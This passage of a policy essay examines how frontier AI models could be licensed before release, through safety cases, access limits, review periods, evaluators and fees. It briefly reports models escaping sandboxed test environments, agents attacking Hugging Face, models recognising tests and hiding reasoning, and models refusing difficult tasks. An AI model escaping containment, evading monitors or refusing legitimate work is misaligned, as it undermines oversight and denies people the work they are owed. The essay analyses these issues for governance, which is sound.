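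The argument that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI put Astra in its highest danger category for hacking, so it could hardly argue that the model was incapable of a serious attack. The developer of such a model has to show that the safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for future systems, and they don't claim that their own sketch would be good enough even for a current one.

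Critics say safety cases can give false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they had missed the key dangers. They had prepared it as if the burden of proof were on anyone who thought the aircraft unsafe.

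*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent", but companies have started to use the term. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

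According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would have developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block the training run. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody, including the agents, can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

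The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and that staff would write down how it might go wrong. He would welcome these steps but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, partly because he distrusts lists of known risks. This is a good objection, because a developer could address every risk on such a list and still have no argument that the list is complete.

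Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter approach in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator would set limits on particular risks, and a developer would have to make a positive case that its work stays below them, since looking for danger and finding none would not be enough. The evidence could include how the model behaves, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, how it was trained, and how well the company handles security and emergencies.

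OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had found a problem. Under an affirmative safety rule, the doubts about monitoring GPT-6 Astra would also have counted against its release, although nobody had found it misbehaving in secret. OpenAI would have had to show that its other evidence made up for what the monitors could no longer detect.

OpenAI has since moved towards this idea. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of ability. The first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. Showing this is narrower than proving that the model's aims are good, and a reviewer could test it by asking a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors catch it.

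### Licensing what a model can reach

A licence could also rest on what a model can access. A reviewer can check whether it has an internet connection, which passwords it holds and who can cut it off. These questions have much clearer answers than questions about its aims.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it mainly relies on restricting what models can access. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed software environments) and behind barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These attacks give evidence of whether the barriers work, as regular test starts do for a backup diesel generator, and they are a suitable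 test when the opponent searches for weaknesses.

Limiting reach mostly reduces the damage a bad model can do, so the developer needs weaker evidence that the model is good. Take the earlier model that is good at finding software flaws, where an attack would cost $5 billion and withholding a harmless model would cost $100 million. Release made sense only if the chance of an attack was below about 2%. Suppose the developer offers a version that can read only the customer's own code on a computer with no network connection. It is less useful, so withholding it costs only $40 million, but the worst damage falls to $100 million. The limit becomes

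40 / (40 + 100) ≈ 29%,

and the careful evaluator who put the chance at 5% could accept it.

Those figures depend on the restrictions working. Engadget reports that OpenAI has admitted its models escaped their isolated test environments several times. The company now says nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A licence of this kind would therefore require monitoring and repeated attempts to break the barriers, as well as a diagram of them.

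Limiting what a model can access doesn't prevent every danger. A model with no network connection could still explain how to make a dangerous virus, and a person could carry out the steps. The limits also fail if the weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model decides what it can access. Customers often pay for the access that a cautious licence would restrict, such as to their email, files and web browser. OpenAI says that alignment matters more as models get broader access. A developer could rely mostly on access limits to show that training, testing and narrow products are safe, but could rely on them much less for a general assistant.

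### When the test costs little

An expensive drug trial also deters companies from submitting bad products, because submitting one is worthwhile only if its chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial.

Suppose that testing an AI model costs $20 million and that approval would bring $4 billion in profit. The test deters a developer with an unsafe model only if such a model passes less than 0.5% of the time. For the average drug, Tetenov's figure was 14.9%. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, the developer can expect to gain

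0.05 × $4 billion − $20 million = $180 million

by trying its luck. A three-month review wouldn't change this much. If it cut the profit by a quarter, the developer would lose that money only if it won approval, and the gamble would still be worth $130 million.

A pass is weaker evidence if the developer has made repeated attempts. A developer with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. It can retrain a model in much less time than a drug company needs for another trial, and retraining on the failed tests may teach the model those tests instead of better behaviour. OpenAI's plan to reuse the GPT-6.1 Astra base model is a reasonable way to fix a fault. However, a regulator would want tests that the developer had never seen and a record of every earlier failure.

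Penalties could deter developers from seeking approval for models they know are unsafe, which the cost of testing doesn't do. If there is an even chance that somebody later finds out that a developer got an unsafe model through, the fine would have to be more than about $7.2 billion to make the gamble unprofitable in this example. But no company could pay for the damage after a catastrophe, and a fine doesn't deter a company that believes its model is safe. Most developers probably believe that or don't know whether their model is safe, and for them the tests are useful because of what they can learn from the results.

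Besides paying for testing, a developer that holds back a model it has doubts about loses customers to a developer that doesn't hold back, unless both have to meet the same requirement. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards.

### Should the benefits count?

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, while the NRC can't overlook a missing safeguard because a region needs electricity. Hinton's November proposal and the auditors' test in the FRONTIER Act both follow the drug-approval model.

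A regulator has good reason to count a model's benefits as well as its dangers. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a regulator that considered only the danger would keep it from both groups. Ignoring benefits would also favour models that refuse difficult tasks, and OpenAI's trade-off between overstepping and laziness suggests that developers do face that choice.

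But estimates of AI's benefits can be enormous, and a large enough number justifies almost anything. Suppose a developer claims that its model will bring $1 trillion of benefits a year, and that the worst plausible disaster would cost $5 trillion. By the varnish formula, release would make sense at any chance of disaster below

1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%.

The calculation is wrong, because customers would still have the previous model. If that model provides 95% of the benefit, delaying the new one by three months loses $12.5 billion, and the limit falls to about 0.25%. A regulator that weighs benefits should therefore ask what the new model adds to those already on sale, much as doctors ask whether a drug is better than the existing treatment.

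An AI model could carry out an attack that cuts off electricity to people who have never used it. These people are more like a reactor's neighbours than like patients who accept a toxic drug, which is a good reason to set a limit on catastrophic risk that applies whatever the commercial benefit. Below that limit, a regulator could weigh the harm of bad advice to users against the benefit of useful advice, as the FDA weighs a drug's side effects against its benefits.

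The hardest cases are those in which the benefit of a release is protection from harm. When the NRC decides on adequate protection, it doesn't count the coal smoke a reactor would prevent as a benefit, although that smoke kills people who never agreed to breathe it. If a new model would let hospitals and power companies repair their software before criminals with a similar model attack it, withholding it could also put bystanders at risk. A regulator could count that benefit and still ignore the developer's profits, but it would need evidence that the hospitals and power companies would get the model first and use it in time.

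## Who would review the applications, and how fast

AI developers release models much faster than drug and reactor companies release products. The FDA takes about a year to review a drug with a new active ingredient, and the NRC now has 18 months to decide on a new reactor. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among frontier models changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about seven times during a year-long review.

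A model can still sell well after it loses the lead. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing, puts the usual life of a model at 10 to 15 months, and a review as long as the FDA's would use up most of that. But if every model had to wait a month, each would stay on sale for as long as before, because its successor would also arrive a month later. Customers would always get new models a month late, but the delay wouldn't grow unless the wait also slowed work on the next model.

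### Thirty days, forty-five or ninety

The executive order of June 2026 offers the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to trusted partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider building that time into their release schedules. A commentary on the legal site Lawfare argues that developers may agree to two or three weeks of testing even if no law requires it, because none wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test.

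The Senate bill for an AI Safety Board and Amodei's November outline propose the longer review periods. Under Amodei's outline, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors.

| Window | Weeks | What reviewers could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (executive order) | About 4 | Rerun a sample of the developer's tests and try new attacks on the guardrails |
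| 45 days (AI Safety Board bill) | About 6 | The same, and check one round of fixes |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's outline) | 9 to 13 | Also run small experiments with people and watch the model work for several weeks |

The speed of review depends more on expert time than on computing time, because reviewers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in 100,000 sessions, a developer would need 300,000 sessions without misbehaviour. If a monitor flagged one session in 100 as suspicious, and an expert needed two hours to decide whether a flagged session showed real misbehaviour, the 3,000 flagged sessions would take 6,000 hours, or nearly four weeks of work for 40 experts.

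Running more copies of a model doesn't speed up tests for behaviour that appears only after the model has worked on one project for two months. It also doesn't speed up an experiment on whether a beginner can carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help, since people have to learn and do the work. A reviewer with 30 days would have to rely on the developer for these studies and check its methods, as the FDA does with drug trials.

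What happens when the review period ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

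The review period in OpenAI's framework is weaker than the sixty-day clock in the 1938 drug law, because the framework doesn't let CAISI restart the period the way Frances Kelsey restarted the sixty-day clock.

### Staff and fees

Khan thinks an agency would struggle more to hire experts than to pay for computing, since testing a finished model costs far less than training it. Most people with the right skills work for the developers, who pay much more than the government. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap. According to Roll Call, a bipartisan draft House bill released in June would allow higher pay for technical experts and give CAISI $100 million a year plus the fees from licensing private evaluators.

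Would $100 million be enough? Suppose that five developers each submit four models a year and that each review takes 30 days. The average number of reviews going on at once would be

20 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.6,

so an agency with 100 technical staff could put about 60 people on each. At $500,000 a person, including equipment and secure offices, they would cost half the budget. But if each model also had five major updates a year, as GPT-4o did, and every update needed a full review, about ten reviews would be going on at once, with ten people on each. The rule on which updates count therefore affects the quality of the reviews as well as the developers' workload.

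Developers could pay for the reviews through fees. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA charged a company nearly $4.7 million for a full drug application, and fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of its human drugs programme. The NRC bills applicants by the hour. If five AI developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. If the fee is the same whether an application is approved or refused, it gives officials no direct reason to approve. But an agency that depends on fees still has to negotiate them with the industry, as the FDA does every five years.

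The agency would also have to hire from the companies it reviews, and some of its staff would expect to go back. Khan recommends that officials stay out of decisions about former employers and wait before taking jobs with developers. She worries more about who designs the tests. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers, using measurements they supply, and whoever chooses the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous.

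### People on site

Besides reviewing documents, the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, usually at least two. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice, and they normally have to move on after seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Someone on site might have questioned the test environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a company can ask an evaluator it let in voluntarily to leave, whereas the law guarantees a resident inspector's access. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made this point in a letter to Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.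 They asked for compulsory, independent audits.

Even a guaranteed right of access doesn't ensure that inspectors will catch a problem. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed the acid eating through the reactor lid. An evaluator at an AI company would likewise have to know what to look for, and would need an official outside the company who could act on a warning.

Advisory committees give a regulator a different kind of help, because their members don't work for the agency and usually advise it in public. In November 2020, none of the FDA's eleven advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted that its one successful trial was good primary evidence that the drug worked. The vote wasn't binding, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021. Three advisers resigned. Because the vote was public, people could see that the agency had overruled its advisers.

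Nobody can currently make that comparison for AI reviews. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House had shared outlines of its review framework with a few technology companies by September but had not published the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the document. An AI committee would need members with security clearances and no financial ties to developers, and few people may meet both requirements.

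### Private evaluators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Every frontier model would be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not exist yet.

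Private evaluators can pay better than the government and try different methods. Khan replies that governments usually hand assessments to private firms when there are too many for officials to do themselves, and that there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might start sooner, and their income would not depend on keeping a particular client. She accepts that a mix of government and private testers could make sense if the number of models and internal uses grows.

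If developers choose their evaluators, they have a reason to look for a lenient one. Suppose that five firms each have a 20% chance of passing a doubtful model, and that their judgements are independent. The chance that at least one of them would pass it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If an official picks the firm at random, the chance is 20%. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, especially when the stakes are high, and that the industry could pay them through a common fund. The draft bill Anthropic showed lawmakers in October seems looser. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators paid this way would still want to be hired again the next year.

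The FAA has long let employees of aircraft companies do part of its work, since its own engineers could never check every part of an airliner. By the 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve some of the company's work on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later published, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it pitched too high into the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, which the single-failure criterion for reactors would not allow in a safety system. During development, Boeing made the adjustments MCAS could make about four times as large, and several key FAA engineers did not know about the change. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air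 flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. Two days after the second crash, it still said it had no basis for grounding them. It grounded them the next day, after many other countries had already acted. As at Davis-Besse, officials wanted stronger evidence to stop a product they had approved than they would have needed to refuse it in the first place.

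Delegation can work. FAA engineers had relied on company staff for decades, and no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Delegation failed with MCAS because the FAA didn't know enough about the new feature to realize that the agency should check it directly. In 2020 Congress limited what the FAA may delegate on new safety-critical features and required it to approve the individuals who do the delegated work.

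Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluators would not be the developer's employees, which should reduce the pressure on them. But nearly everything in a frontier model is new, so an agency could not simply review the unusual parts itself and leave the rest to the evaluators. It would need enough experts to repeat some of the evaluators' work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would let private evaluators assist but leave every binding decision to the government.

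WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat in the incoming Senate, lists robust third-party evaluation among his priorities. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may move faster than Congress. If several states set up their own reviews, they would compete with Washington for the same few experts.

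### Favouritism and vague standards

An official who can refuse a licence can use that power against a company the president dislikes. The Cato Institute predicts that a licensing agency would punish disfavoured companies, and thinks the danger is especially great for a product that produces text and images. The worry is plausible. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it forced the company to suspend its best models.

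Cato calls the FDA's kind of approval deeply flawed, but considers the informal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI worse in some ways. Under a law passed by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasons, and companies could criticise and appeal the decision. In June 2026, Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public learned of the alleged flaw from the press. The Institute for Law & AI similarly objects that, even if officials were right about the danger, they improvised with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

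That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the alternative to licensing is no government control. But a court that takes a year to overturn a refusal doesn't help much when a model leads for seven weeks, and a hostile official could keep asking for more information. Anthropic's framework is meant to limit this by requiring the agency to hold models of equal ability to the same standards and by giving developers a fast route to court. Its October draft would also stop any other federal department from suspending a model, according to CNA. Publishing every company's results on the same tests would also make a politically motivated refusal easier to spot.

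The standards are harder to fix. Cato complains that nobody outside the government knows what made Anthropic's models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains why a regulator can't simply write a precise test. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. The AI Now Institute warns of the same "check-box certification" under an FDA for AI. Schuett and colleagues would have the regulator start with broad principles, watch closely how companies follow them, and add more specific rules as it learns.

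The first AI applicants would not have detailed regulations like the NRC's to guide them, and Schuett and colleagues assume that large developers can cope with the uncertainty. An agency could reduce it by publishing the limits a model must stay under while keeping the test questions secret.

### Is a model speech?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models have some First Amendment protection and that requiring approval before release looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before publishing. American courts presume such rules are invalid.

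In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the leading case on licences for speech, the Supreme Court considered a state law that made cinemas submit films to censors before showing them. It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, must act quickly, and must either allow the film or go to court. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, they would probably strike down a drug-style licence, because such a licence is refused when the evidence is inconclusive. A federal appeals panel took a similar view of export licences for encryption code in 1999, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules.

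The reply is that a licence would regulate what a model can do, such as break into a hospital's computers, whatever opinions it expresses. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the safeguards from *Freedman*, because the permits did not depend on what people wanted to say. That argument works well for a model that can carry out attacks by itself but is weaker for one that only explains how to make a pathogen, since the danger then lies in the words. Nobody knows where the courts would draw the line. The FRONTIER Act is safer on this point than a drug-style licence, because the secretary of commerce has to justify an order and the order soon expires.

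### Small companies and lost benefits

Big companies can pay for lawyers and withstand delays that start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't. When Anthropic published its proposals in June, Axios expected critics to accuse the company of wanting strict rules that would lock in its dominance. Khan calls compulsory tests a "tollbooth" at the moment a start-up reaches the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

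A high threshold answers much of this. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. They must also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The $20 million fee from the earlier example would be at most 2% of that research budget. But a company with $300 million in revenue and a small research budget could release a model that is just as good at hacking as a licensed one, without any review. A threshold based on ability would cover that model, but the company would then have to pay for at least enough testing to show whether the model met the threshold.

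The argument that slow review deprives people of benefits is stronger for AI than for any single drug, because a general model is useful to people in almost every job. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, as with drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded to him by recalling the more than 1,000 patients and activists who protested outside the FDA in 1988 for access to experimental AIDS treatments. It also argues that officials are blamed for bad approvals but hardly ever for the deaths of people waiting for treatment.

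How much a delay costs depends on its length and on what people can use in the meantime. Suppose that a new model would add $50 billion a year to the benefits of those already on sale. A month's delay costs about $4 billion and a year's costs $50 billion. If the worst plausible disaster would cost $5 trillion, a month of review is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that disaster by more than

4 / 5,000 = 0.08%.

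A year of review is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 1%. A short review by competent reviewers is therefore easy to justify, but one as long as the FDA's would have to cut the risk by much more. The essay accepts that people who defend computer networks should get powerful models early, so they would not have to wait for the review to end.

### Developers who don't apply

A licensing requirement restrains only the companies subject to it. If American developers have to wait for approval while Chinese companies publish weights that anyone can download, customers may switch to models that no regulator has reviewed.

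The size of this problem depends on how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. By late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 58 points. According to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of the other open models Xiaomi compared it with. That gap of about 12 points is considerable, but it is hard to convert into months.

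If the lag is still about three months, a 30-day review would leave an American company about two months to sell its model before an open model catches up, and a 90-day review would leave it none. The company would lose sales but not its technical lead, since its engineers could keep working on the next model during the review. Rivals that train their models on its model's answers would also have to wait until the release.

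Refusing a licence also achieves less when open models catch up quickly. If an open model can do the same thing three months later, the refusal mostly gives defenders three months to repair their software.

Foreign drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and Congress could require the same of foreign companies that sell access to their models. It could also bar American cloud companies from hosting unlicensed models, and federal agencies and their contractors from using them. Most businesses would probably obey, much as hospitals avoid unapproved medicines because insurers refuse to pay for them, but a criminal who has downloaded the weights would not.

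A licence is much easier to enforce against the few leading American developers, which have valuable businesses to lose and data centres that are hard to hide. Anthropic's framework would add protection for employees who report violations and fines that rise with worldwide revenue. These methods work less well against a developer abroad with no American assets.

Open weights are a problem even when the developer is American and cooperative, because nobody can recall them. Khan adds that the developer can't see how people use the files, so it can't report incidents. Reviewers would need to finish all their work before release, whereas with a hosted model they could spread it over the model's life. A 30-day limit is therefore much riskier for open weights than for a model its developer can switch off.
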